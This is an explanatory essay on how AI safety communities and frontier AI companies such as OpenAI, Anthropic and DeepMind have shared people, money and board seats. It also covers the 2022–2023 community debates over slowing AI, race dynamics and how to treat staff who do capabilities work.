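# AI safety communities and the people who work at AI companies

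## How AI safety communities and AI companies came to share people

AI safety communities are overlapping networks of people who think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction, and who try to prevent one. Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The two groups have drawn on the same people since at least 2010. Community members introduced founders to investors, paid for early research, sat on company boards and took jobs at the companies, and some founders came from the communities. Other members think the companies are building what they fear. Since 2022, members have argued publicly about how to treat company staff and whether to work for the companies.

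### Who belongs to the two groups

The AI safety communities include several groups. Rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a website for essays on reasoning and AI started by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. Many of them live in Berkeley, California. Effective altruists try to find out what helps others most and put their money or careers towards it. Many of them came to focus on AI risk, and their movement became a main source of money and recruits for AI safety. The communities also include researchers at universities and at non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, and campaign groups such as PauseAI, which want governments to halt the development of more powerful systems.

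In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argue that these circles have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together. The study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, decides to work on AI risk, and takes a job at a technology company building large language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers from the forums. Ahmed and colleagues say the story approximates a very real path. If so, the community's own discussions often lead people to company jobs, and those who take them don't feel that they have left the community.

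Membership in these communities is still loosely defined. Issa Rice, who runs AI Watch, a directory of people and organisations in the field, warns readers that a listing is "mostly a sociological indication", meaning that someone moves in these circles and claims to work on safety. A listing is not a judgement on whether the work makes AI any safer.

A frontier AI company employs many people who don't work on safety. Pre-training teams train a model on huge amounts of text. Other teams then shape the model into an assistant, keep the computing clusters running, and build and sell products. The company also employs alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend, security staff, who protect the trained models from theft, and policy staff, who write the company's rules and talk to governments.

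### Capabilities work, safety work and the case of human feedback

People in the communities classify some of these jobs as capabilities work, meaning work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or to bring powerful systems sooner. Pre-training is a clear example. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team is responsible for the training runs that give Claude, Anthropic's model, its core knowledge and capabilities.

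Safety work is harder to define. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simplest definition, that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They argue that this definition doesn't match how safety researchers and organisations talk. In the communities, the term usually refers more narrowly to work meant to reduce the risk that AI systems cause a catastrophe, including alignment research, security and policy.

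A problem with these two definitions is that one project can meet both, because capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its aim.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard example. After pre-training, a language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by writing more questions. In RLHF, developers have the model write several answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. They train a second model to predict those preferences, use it to score new answers from the first model, and then train the first model further towards answers that score well.

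Paul Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped RLHF, and he worked on the method at OpenAI as safety research. According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a post on the method's flaws, he later described it as a "basic solution" that would free researchers to work on harder alignment problems, such as debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a human judge. The thought is that researchers need to get an ordinary model to follow simple preferences before they can study how to supervise a very capable one. In January 2023, Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that he still stood behind his reasons for the work, though he did not claim that all progress on RLHF was progress on alignment.

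By then OpenAI had used the technique in ChatGPT. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader objected that human feedback was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and its predecessor, GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which the reader's best guess equated to something like $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. Christiano thought the technique mattered little to the companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well.

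Another comment in the thread made the argument from replaceability, which is that a piece of work changes little if someone else would have done it anyway. ChatGPT came from a team under John Schulman, an OpenAI researcher who already specialised in reinforcement learning, and according to the comment he "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good".

Neither side had measured anything. The $10 billion figure is a guess, and its author presented it as one. The reply depends on an interpretation of one man's tastes. If Schulman's team would have built the method anyway, Christiano did little to speed up AI, but he also deserves less credit for any safety benefit, unless it helped to have the method some years earlier and in the hands of people who cared about the risk. The dispute matters more because people on both sides of it worked together at OpenAI. How they came to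 work there goes back to the founding of OpenAI's oldest rival.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, and two colleagues in Britain were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do anything the brain can. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history that draws on more than 80 interviews, reports that all three had a connection to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his venture capital firm put in £1.4 million and became the first major investor in DeepMind.

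Jaan Tallinn, who had made a fortune from Skype, became involved with DeepMind in a similar way. He was sceptical about AI risk until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco airport, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He later became an early backer and board member of the company. He said his aim was to "displace money that doesn't care".

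DeepMind's founders similarly believed that understanding the dangers made them unusually well placed to protect the world from them. When they sold the company to Google for $650 million, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any general intelligence it built. It is hard to say how much the communities contributed to all this. Yudkowsky helped Hassabis meet Thiel, but Hassabis had been preparing for the meeting for a year and might well have found another way to reach him.

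OpenAI began in late 2015 with less help from the communities. Elon Musk founded it with Sam Altman and several researchers. He had invested in DeepMind but lost any influence over it when Google bought the company. Dario Amodei, who had ties to effective altruism and had got to know Tallinn through MIRI, was at OpenAI from the start. Christiano joined after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models. By 2021, he had moved to the non-profit Alignment Research Center and was also an associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford (Filan, 2021).

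### The 2017 grant

The largest formal link between the communities and OpenAI came in March 2017. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years, $30 million in total, to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

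Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains the reasoning. The funder wanted close involvement with one of the few organisations that were explicitly working towards transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. If such AI arrived within 20 years, it reasoned, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership that the money would secure. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

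Open Philanthropy also hoped the tie would give safety research more legitimacy and improve "career options for leading thinkers" who wanted to do it. So the later movement of safety researchers into companies was partly something the funder had set out to encourage.

The size of the grant startled people, as Open Philanthropy had expected. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the write-up of a grant from October 2017, puts MIRI's award at $3.75 million, also over three years. The organisation building advanced AI received eight times as much as MIRI, whose founder had warned Tallinn about the technology.

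The write-up includes a short paragraph of disclosures near the end. Dario Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties are relevant to the decision itself, because Open Philanthropy wrote that its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates rested "in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It did not say which advisers, so readers cannot tell whether two employees of the recipient helped to recommend it. However, OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy first, asking about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy also consulted other organisations, including safety groups, before deciding. It published the ties, which let outsiders see the conflict but not judge whether advisers from elsewhere would have agreed.

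Open Philanthropy planned to ask, at the end of the three years, whether the partnership had produced concrete differences in what OpenAI did. In a later interview quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Karnofsky said that the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance.

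### The group that left to found Anthropic

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario Amodei was leading the work on GPT-3 at the time, so he is hard to classify as either a capabilities or a safety person. He thought the Microsoft deal was pulling OpenAI in a commercial direction. According to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers went to the board to try to push Altman out. They failed, and they left. In 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists started Anthropic, with Daniela Amodei as a co-founder and later its president. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, similarly say the group worried that OpenAI was neglecting safety research in favour of products.

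Tallinn called Amodei as soon as he heard about the departure, and he led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million. He told Semafor that a company devoted to safety seemed a good thing, but he also called it "proliferation", since one more competitor might make everyone go faster. He did not want a board seat and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had moved to Open Philanthropy. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then a leading donor to effective altruist causes, later invested $500 million. Tallinn has since kept ties to both AI companies and the safety communities. In 2026 the podcaster Steve Hsu interviewed him at Lighthaven, a venue that rationalists run in Berkeley.

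### Holden Karnofsky, from funder to employee

Karnofsky has held roles at most of these institutions. According to the Berkman Klein Center's short biography, *Holden Karnofsky*, he co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and then Open Philanthropy. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. When he left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, he was married to Daniela Amodei and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

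In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that he was leaving Open Philanthropy partly because he no longer did much grant-making and wanted less confusion about his influence over its grants, especially since his wife was president of a large AI company. He stayed on its board for the time being. At Carnegie, a think tank, he would study which AI capabilities could lead to catastrophe and what protections companies should have ready before developing those capabilities.

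A commenter, Adam Scholl, thought the move made things worse. He wrote that influence over national policy was more worrying than influence over grants, and that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who stood to lose the most money if governments paused AI. He asked whether Karnofsky was doing anything about this, such as selling the shares.

Karnofsky answered that the shares, and the decision about them, were his wife's, and that they carried voting rights which mattered for how Anthropic was run. He said selling them would change little, since nobody could call him impartial while he was married to the company's president. He acknowledged "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away". He also pointed out that he had publicly said he would have the world pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the measures he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the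 shares. He did not expect everyone to find this reassuring. His main safeguard was that the Carnegie job was limited. He would control no grants, only his own time and arguments, and people could judge the arguments on their merits.

That safeguard lasted about nine months. In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic under the generic title "member of technical staff". He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its more powerful models, and on other planning for highly advanced AI. He had written about the same subject at Carnegie, so by the definitions above he moved from one piece of safety work to another. But he now helps write such rules instead of only recommending them, and his family holds shares in the company that they apply to.

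## Whether to befriend, oppose or criticise company staff: the arguments of 2022 and 2023

When Adam Scholl questioned Karnofsky about his wife's shares in 2024, people in the AI safety communities had been arguing for two years about how to treat AI companies and their staff. Some wanted to keep the companies as allies, and others wanted to campaign against them. They also disagreed about how to treat individual employees, which is a separate question because someone can want governments to restrain OpenAI and still enjoy having dinner with friends who work there.

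### Scott Alexander's "fossil fuel community"

In 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with many readers among rationalists and effective altruists, published an essay called "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental campaigners belonged to one "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would work on "fossil fuel capabilities", and Greenpeace and the Sierra Club on "fossil fuel safety". They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety now works this way. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which he called the two biggest capabilities companies.

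He allowed that the companies might be right that building AI and aligning it go together, as building aeroplanes goes with stopping them from crashing. But many people in AI safety believe that unaligned AI could end the world and that nobody yet knows how to align it. They think the best hope is to delay superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until somebody works out how to align it, so helping to advance AI looks like the opposite of their plan.

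The case for hostility follows from those beliefs, and Alexander's version was mild. He ruled out anything violent or illegal, because a movement that tries it loses its support immediately. People might "glare a little" at a friend who goes into capabilities research, instead of getting excited about the friend's new project, as they do now. They might also press for regulation, even if they didn't trust governments to regulate wisely, since clumsy rules can stop an industry too. His examples were the European Union's ban on genetically modified organisms and American restrictions on nuclear power.

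To explain why most people in the movement did neither, Alexander first pointed out that safety proponents had started the best capabilities companies, and had done so for safety reasons. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Hassabis had said that it might be best to pause as superintelligence came closer, so that the world's best minds could analyse the system in detail. Alexander found OpenAI harder to explain, because its founders had probably started a race by creating it and so couldn't say they were avoiding one.

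Alexander's argument centres on the race between AI companies. If many compete to be first, each will take the basic safety measures that make a product work but have little time for more distant worries, whereas a single team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace. A campaign by the safety communities to shame the companies would do most damage to those most sensitive to shame, which in 2022 were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders slowed down, or their employees "grumbled and quit", the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety. Alexander asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to get it in 2044.

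Regulation could avoid this problem by slowing every company at once. He considered a coalition with trade unions, privacy campaigners and others who distrust AI for their own reasons. He also considered limits on training data, government safety standards, and rules that the largest companies would welcome because those rules would shut out smaller rivals. The biggest difficulty was China, which American rules don't bind, so he added a third option to his question, in which China gets superintelligence in 2048. He told people in AI policy that an agreement with China sounded very hard. They asked whether it was harder than solving the alignment problem, and he conceded the point.

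He ended by asking whether the safety communities should keep "a sort of alliance" with the companies. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Some were discussing a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Safety teams also had to recruit from AI researchers, most of whom were neutral or friendly towards AI safety. If the communities openly opposed AI research, those researchers might come to see them as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He called the argument for turning on the companies "pretty slim".

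Much of this depends on how many years a campaign would delay AI and how much more careful the present leaders are than whoever would replace them. Alexander estimated neither. He said he had invented the dates 2040 and 2044, and that if the real dates were 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might transform alignment research. A reader who thinks the laggards are far behind, or that the leaders' good intentions wouldn't save anyone, can accept every step of the argument and still want the campaign.

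He also changed what he meant by hostility during the essay, from glaring at a friend and asking for regulation to trying as hard as possible to prevent AI research. Most of the drawbacks he listed come from the second kind. DeepMind would be very unlikely to close its safety team because friends of some of its engineers disapproved of their work. But his point about shame does apply to a friend's disapproval, which also works only on people who care what the safety communities think.

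### Katja Grace on races and restraint

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, had spent months arguing with friends about slowing AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she replied to Alexander's objections and to others she had heard. She had no strong view on whether any particular effort to slow AI should go ahead, though her first guess was "probably". She thought people around her had dismissed the idea without much thought. She said they had been willing to spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet treated coordinating large numbers of people as a delusion.

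She argued that restraint is ordinary, listing valuable technologies that have been held back by worries about safety or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with little in common have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement. Commercial pressure can also be weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed what mould did to bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939.

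These examples are good evidence that societies can leave a profitable technology alone. They are weaker evidence about AI, because large companies were already selling it by the end of 2022, whereas there was no cloning industry that had to be persuaded to shrink.

Grace also thought that people imagined coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that everyone is tempted to break, when stigma coordinates people too. Almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, though many admire them, because it goes against custom. If enough people came to think of some AI research as shameful, fewer would take part, including people who had never been persuaded of the danger. Grace therefore treated disapproval of company staff, which Alexander thought might be a blunder, as one of the ordinary ways to slow a technology.

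Her reply to the argument from races uses a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. These rules describe an ordinary arms race. In her other versions, if anyone builds, there is some chance that everything is destroyed and both players lose ten units. The table gives one player's expected payoff.

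| | Arms race, no chance of doom | 50% chance of doom | Certain doom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

In the arms race, a player does best to build whatever the rival does, and with these payoffs that remains true until the chance of doom reaches 45%. Between 45% and 90%, the best choice is to copy the rival, so two players who trust each other can both hold back. Above 90%, the best choice is not to build, whatever the rival does.

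Grace stressed that her numbers were made up and that extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of research. If each player would lose 1,000 units from doom instead of ten, a player whose rival holds back should also hold back once the risk passes about 0.9%. But a player whose rival builds anyway should still build until the risk reaches 90%, because the game assumes that the rival has already exposed everyone to the danger and a second builder adds nothing to it. That assumption is doubtful, since a competitor can make the leader hurry. Still, the game shows that the disagreement is about what rivals would do. Someone can defend working for a careful company even at a frightening level of risk if they think China or Facebook will build regardless, but not if they think those rivals would stop if the leaders did.

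She built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and one side puts no effort into safety. The other side still does best by putting all its effort into safety and giving up any chance of winning, because its rival then wins with the benefit of half that work. She said the models weren't very good, but they do show that "the other side will win" is not enough by itself to justify going faster.

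Grace objected most strongly to the idea that campaigning for slower progress would mean "defecting", or breaking faith with allies. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, had worried that attempts to regulate AI research would fail and would make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace answered that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that they have no moral right to endanger it, so campaigners would not be violating such a right. If the fear is that companies would retaliate, she wrote, people should call it "we might get punished". She also asked who "we" were, since even if the safety communities had to stay on good terms with the companies, plenty of people outside them could campaign.

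She was right about the word, but changing it doesn't remove the harm Alexander described. A safety researcher can lose access to a model even if nobody behaved dishonourably. Her suggestion about outsiders is more useful because it lets campaigners and researchers divide the work. But this can succeed only if company leaders can tell the two groups apart, which is difficult when the groups share funders and friends.

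Her claim that many AI researchers already share the worry has mixed support. She cited a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and found that 3% named existential risk as their top worry. Both results can be true, because a person may think there is a one in twenty chance of extinction and still spend more time worrying about misinformation. But a campaign that counts on AI researchers as allies needs them to care enough about the risk to make sacrifices, and the 3% figure is discouraging on that point.

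### One safety researcher for five capabilities researchers

Some defenders of friendly relations accepted that capabilities work does harm but argued that tolerating it was worthwhile if it brought in enough safety researchers. In a 2022 EA Forum discussion about ostracising capabilities researchers, one participant described Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, as reasoning that the trade seemed worth it if the communities gained one safety researcher for every five capabilities researchers they tolerated or enabled. The participant was paraphrasing "the kind of math" Ngo was doing, so the ratio is better read as an illustration than as his estimate. Another participant credited Ngo with suggesting that people respectfully tell capabilities researchers their work could be harmful.

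Let b be the reduction in risk from one more safety researcher, and h the increase in risk from one more capabilities researcher. If one safety researcher and five capabilities researchers are all in the field because the communities were tolerant, that tolerance reduces risk overall when b is greater than 5h.

However, some of these researchers would have worked at the companies anyway. Suppose that four of the five capabilities researchers would have taken the same jobs even if the communities had treated them coldly, or that the companies would have hired someone just as good. Then tolerance adds only one capabilities researcher, and b need only exceed h. The same correction applies to the benefit. If tolerance accounts for all five capabilities researchers, but half of such safety researchers would have come anyway, b must exceed 10h. Defenders of company jobs often make the first correction,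 which they call replaceability, but forget the second.

A safety researcher might be worth several capabilities researchers because there are fewer of them. In a hypothetical field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding five capabilities researchers enlarges the first group by 0.05%, and adding one safety researcher enlarges the second by 0.1%. If a given percentage increase in safety staff cancels out the same percentage increase in capabilities staff, adding all six people does twice as much good as harm. It would do more harm than good if the field had fewer than five capabilities researchers for each safety researcher.

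All this assumes that more safety research reduces risk. One participant objected that the research might only show that a system isn't safe, and that the companies might then carry on. Another argument was that capabilities work is often the best way to gain skills for safety work, and that a career divided equally between them is probably much better than no work on AI at all. But in such a career the harm comes first, and the benefit comes only if the person switches to safety work before dangerous systems arrive. A critic doubted that most people made the switch and asked how many did.

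In 2023, Ngo gave his own reasons for wanting good relations with AI researchers, which concerned the kind of community AI safety would become more than numbers of people. He was posting on the EA Forum as richard_ngo and, after a reader suggested it, added a note that he worked at OpenAI. He hoped that AI safety would become the community that knew most about the newest systems, so that the brightest young researchers would come there to "nerd out about the models". He feared that campaigning for a pause would produce a gloomier movement, whose members hesitated to pay for ChatGPT and opposed productive research. He admitted that he had caricatured both futures, and said that he too would like AI development to go more slowly.

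One reader reversed his picture of the two futures. In the friendly future, researchers might make small advances too slowly to matter while drawing more talent into capabilities work. In the other, AI safety might follow environmentalists in building broad coalitions, changing national laws and moving hundreds of billions of dollars into cleaner technology. Ngo agreed that climate campaigners had been good at getting money for renewable energy, but he thought alignment research was much harder to speed up that way, because money was less of a constraint and progress was harder to measure. His reply is reasonable if the aim of campaigning is more alignment research, but how well money speeds up research matters less if the aim is delay, as it was for the people Alexander described.

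### When a job counts against a person

The participant who paraphrased the one-to-five trade thought it might be correct, but was still disturbed that members greeted capabilities work with the polite interest people show in any job. The person who had started the discussion went further, arguing that the communities would ostracise a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry and that building or selling AI was worse. That person kept meeting people who did such work, and had just asked one of them about the ethics and received more or less a shrug.

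In March 2023 a user on the EA Forum cited incidents at parties and asked people not to criticise community members who "sell out" to AI companies. Oliver Habryka, who ran the organisation behind LessWrong and closed a shared office in Berkeley soon afterwards, replied that a person's standing should depend on their choice of career. Another user, levin, cited the example of FTX, which had collapsed the previous November. Larks, also a user, and Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing effective altruist, compared working at AI companies to other harmful jobs.

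In such disputes, holding a job against someone can mean criticising them, no longer treating them as a member in good standing, or excluding them altogether. An argument that justifies criticism may not justify the other two.

Criticism leaves the other person free to answer. A pre-training engineer may know that a project is less dangerous than it looks, or may never have heard a friend explain the worry. The founder of FTX, for example, was rich, generous and a member of the movement, and a community that spares such people awkward questions gives up an easy way of finding out that something is wrong. The parallel with AI companies is imperfect, because FTX concealed its fraud and questions to its ordinary staff might have uncovered nothing, whereas AI companies announce their capabilities work.

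The usual objection to criticising company staff is that it pushes them away. It probably does if the critic treats an acquaintance as an enemy, but much less if the critic says the work seems harmful and stays friendly. A general request not to criticise would also be strange in a movement whose members constantly dispute each other's research and donations. It is hard to see why an engineer's work that might help to kill everyone should be more protected from criticism than a poor choice of charity.

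Good standing means that a community treats someone as a trusted member, with access to its events, money and recommendations. Someone who recommends an acquaintance to a funder is vouching for them, and can reasonably consider the acquaintance's job. Standing also influences what people do. The person who started the 2022 discussion said they were vegan partly because the people they most admired cared about it, and thought that disapproval of capabilities work could have the same effect. Others replied that top machine learning researchers have their own circles and don't need the approval of effective altruists. That is true of most of these researchers, but less true of effective altruists who are thinking of joining a company, and they are the people Habryka's rule would affect.

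They are also the people a worried outsider would most want inside the companies. One participant argued that if effective altruists avoid the leading companies, less safety-conscious staff will take their places. How much that matters depends on the job. A cautious person can act on that caution when running security or deciding when to release a model, but it is less clear what they can do while making training runs more efficient. Comparisons with other harmful jobs help here because they make people ask whether they would accept "someone worse would do it" from an arms lobbyist.

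One proposal, between full trust and ostracism, was that people who take capabilities jobs to build career capital could make commitments, for instance to move into safety work by a certain date. Its author ran a cryptocurrency investment group whose members promise to give away all their gains above $2 million after tax, and who don't expect anyone to trust their motives without such a promise. The author admitted that it was less obvious what an AI researcher should promise. Even so, a dated promise would let others check the person's claim that they will work on safety later, which is otherwise almost impossible.

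Habryka's rule is hardest to apply when people disagree about how to classify a job. Christiano considered RLHF safety research, but his critics thought it benefited the AI industry. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* extends the objection to safety researchers at the companies, partly because their alignment techniques can help turn models into products. In 2023 Ngo called the distinction between capabilities and alignment useful for someone choosing a research topic but too unreliable to organise a society around. The same people often do both, and they disagree about which is which. A participant who had defended tolerance in the 2022 discussion returned to it four years later and told an opponent, "you were significantly closer to the correct position than I was", adding that both of them should first have asked whether anyone could draw a clear line between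 the two kinds of research.

That doubt is a reason to limit any loss of standing to clear cases, such as a job making larger models cheaper to train, but not to stop judging altogether. People can recognise pre-training as capabilities work even if they never agree about RLHF.

Exclusion, which means barring someone from events, offices or a social circle, needs the strongest justification. It ends the conversations in which a critic might change an engineer's mind or learn what a company is doing. Mistakes are also harder to correct, because the excluded person can't reply. The safety communities are much smaller than the AI industry, and one participant warned that ostracism could turn people away from alignment work. For most company staff, these harms look larger than the benefit. Some narrower reasons for keeping people out imply no judgement of their character. For example, a group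 planning a campaign against OpenAI can ask OpenAI's employees to leave the meeting because they have a conflict of interest, and still invite them to social events.

### What alignment researchers thought of capabilities work

People on both sides appealed to what the communities believed. The person who started the 2022 discussion thought there was a near consensus that capabilities research was very harmful, and guessed that at least 20% of the community considered even ordinary capabilities work terrible. Some evidence came two years later in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which reported how about 125 alignment researchers answered a survey by AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research.

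Respondents rated two statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. One was that people shouldn't do alignment research if it might also make AI more capable, and the other was that nobody can pursue both alignment and more capable AI, because each goal rules out the other. They generally disagreed with both. Roughly two-thirds of them also seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development, so their tolerance of overlap between the two kinds of work didn't come from enthusiasm for rapid progress.

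Berg and colleagues suggested that respondents thought capabilities research was moving so fast that alignment research could add little to it. Ngo had offered another explanation, that alignment researchers would never get anything done if they had to show that their work had no effect on capabilities. The survey answers fit both explanations equally well.

The survey also cannot show whether respondents thought a capabilities job should count against someone. Both statements concern alignment research and its relation to capabilities, so a person could reject both and still refuse to recommend a pre-training engineer for a grant. The sample was self-selected. Berg and colleagues recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. The respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, who had an obvious reason to think alignment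 and capabilities were compatible. About 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, so the sample was not only students and newcomers.

The survey also asked respondents to guess what their colleagues thought. They expected the community to see capabilities and alignment as incompatible, but most of the respondents did not. If the sample is at all representative, a researcher thinking of joining a company may expect more disapproval than colleagues would feel. Those colleagues may not correct this impression, because each thinks the others are stricter.

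## Offices and venues: the closing of the Lightcone Offices and the rules at Lighthaven

Oliver Habryka thinks a person's standing should depend on their choice of career, and his job required him to make decisions about people's standing. From August 2021 his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, ran a free shared office in Berkeley for people working on catastrophic risk, effective altruism and rationalist projects, and its staff chose whom to let in. In January 2023 they announced its closure. Habryka had begun to doubt whether the communities it served were doing any good, partly because they had helped build the AI companies.

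### Who got a desk

Lightcone rented the space from WeWork and had it running within three weeks. Habryka and Pace (2023) estimated in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that 500 to 600 people used it before it closed in March 2023, including guests and people who came to parties. Over a hundred had more or less permanent access. Three organisations had their main office there: FAR (which does safety research), AI Impacts (where Katja Grace works) and a company called Encultured. Trainees from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, came for two and a half months at a time.

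Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000. Including staff time, which Habryka put at $75,000 a year, the annual total was about $1.4 million. When a reader on the EA Forum asked where Lightcone got its money, Lightcone named Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and, in 2022, FTX's Future Fund.

Ben Pace, who ran the offices with Habryka, wrote that he invited people whose work on catastrophic risk the Lightcone team respected. He also invited people and organisations in good standing among effective altruists, and anyone who worked with them. Signs of good standing included widely read research, a large grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX, and a record of getting a lot done. He kept out people who would put off many others, such as those who lacked basic social skills, and people who had broken important norms by lying or committing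 sexual assault. He wrote that good standing had been the main factor in his choices over the previous twelve months.

Pace's list doesn't include a person's employer. An OpenAI researcher with widely read papers would have met the test, and so would that researcher's collaborators. The test also relied heavily on funders' judgement. A grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX, both of which had helped pay for the offices, counted as evidence of standing. Pace later said he would have expected Sam Bankman-Fried to get a desk if the offices had existed five years earlier and Bankman-Fried had asked for one. Habryka regretted some of the refusals. He had given in to social pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people, and thought this was probably a terrible mistake.

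### Doubts about the AI companies

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 deepened Habryka's distrust, but he had already written down most of his worries the month before.

He believed that people and ideas from the communities had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had brought advanced AI closer. He said he would feel better about a world in which none of the three existed, though he was quite uncertain. He had also noticed that people who worried about AI seemed responsible for much of the progress towards it. Talking about the danger appeared to make people more excited about building it, when he might have expected them to hesitate.

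His claim about the founding of the companies is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. A commenter made a similar point under the announcement, asking for evidence that OpenAI would not exist without effective altruism. The commenter said it wasn't enough to show that important people had talked at effective altruism conferences.

Habryka worried about whether Anthropic could be trusted. As he described its plan, the company would do a lot of capabilities research so that it would have a say when AI became dangerous, and would then behave more carefully than everyone else. He didn't think the plan was doomed, but it depended on the character of Anthropic's leaders, which he felt only marginally better able to judge than that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he wrote, the communities had just added another competitor to an arms race. Pace complained that Dario Amodei had far more money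 and staff than anyone else in the field but had barely explained his views on alignment. From a distance, Amodei seemed to Pace disastrously optimistic about how easy alignment would be.

Both argued that friends and admirers had misjudged FTX's well-intentioned founder and could misjudge another. Neither accused Anthropic of doing anything like what FTX had done. This is a good argument for outside checks on Anthropic, but a weaker one for expecting its plan to fail.

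Habryka also thought that much alignment research was "very suspiciously indistinguishable from capabilities research". He blamed incentives, because researchers who labeled their work as both alignment and capabilities research gained credibility with effective altruists, who had many talented people to recruit and were friends with leading capabilities researchers. Giving capabilities or commercial work a safety label to attract staff, trust or praise is often called safety-washing. Separately, he worried that RLHF drew investment into AI and could make an unaligned model look aligned while it was still weak, so that people would take the alignment problem less seriously.

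These friendships also affected what people felt able to say. Several influential people had asked Habryka to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors with moderation, including over posts about how OpenAI didn't seem to take alignment very seriously. None of these people had first left a comment arguing against the post. By then, Habryka had concluded that the communities should try to delay AI even if this brought them into conflict with the companies. Scott Alexander had argued against such a conflict the same year.

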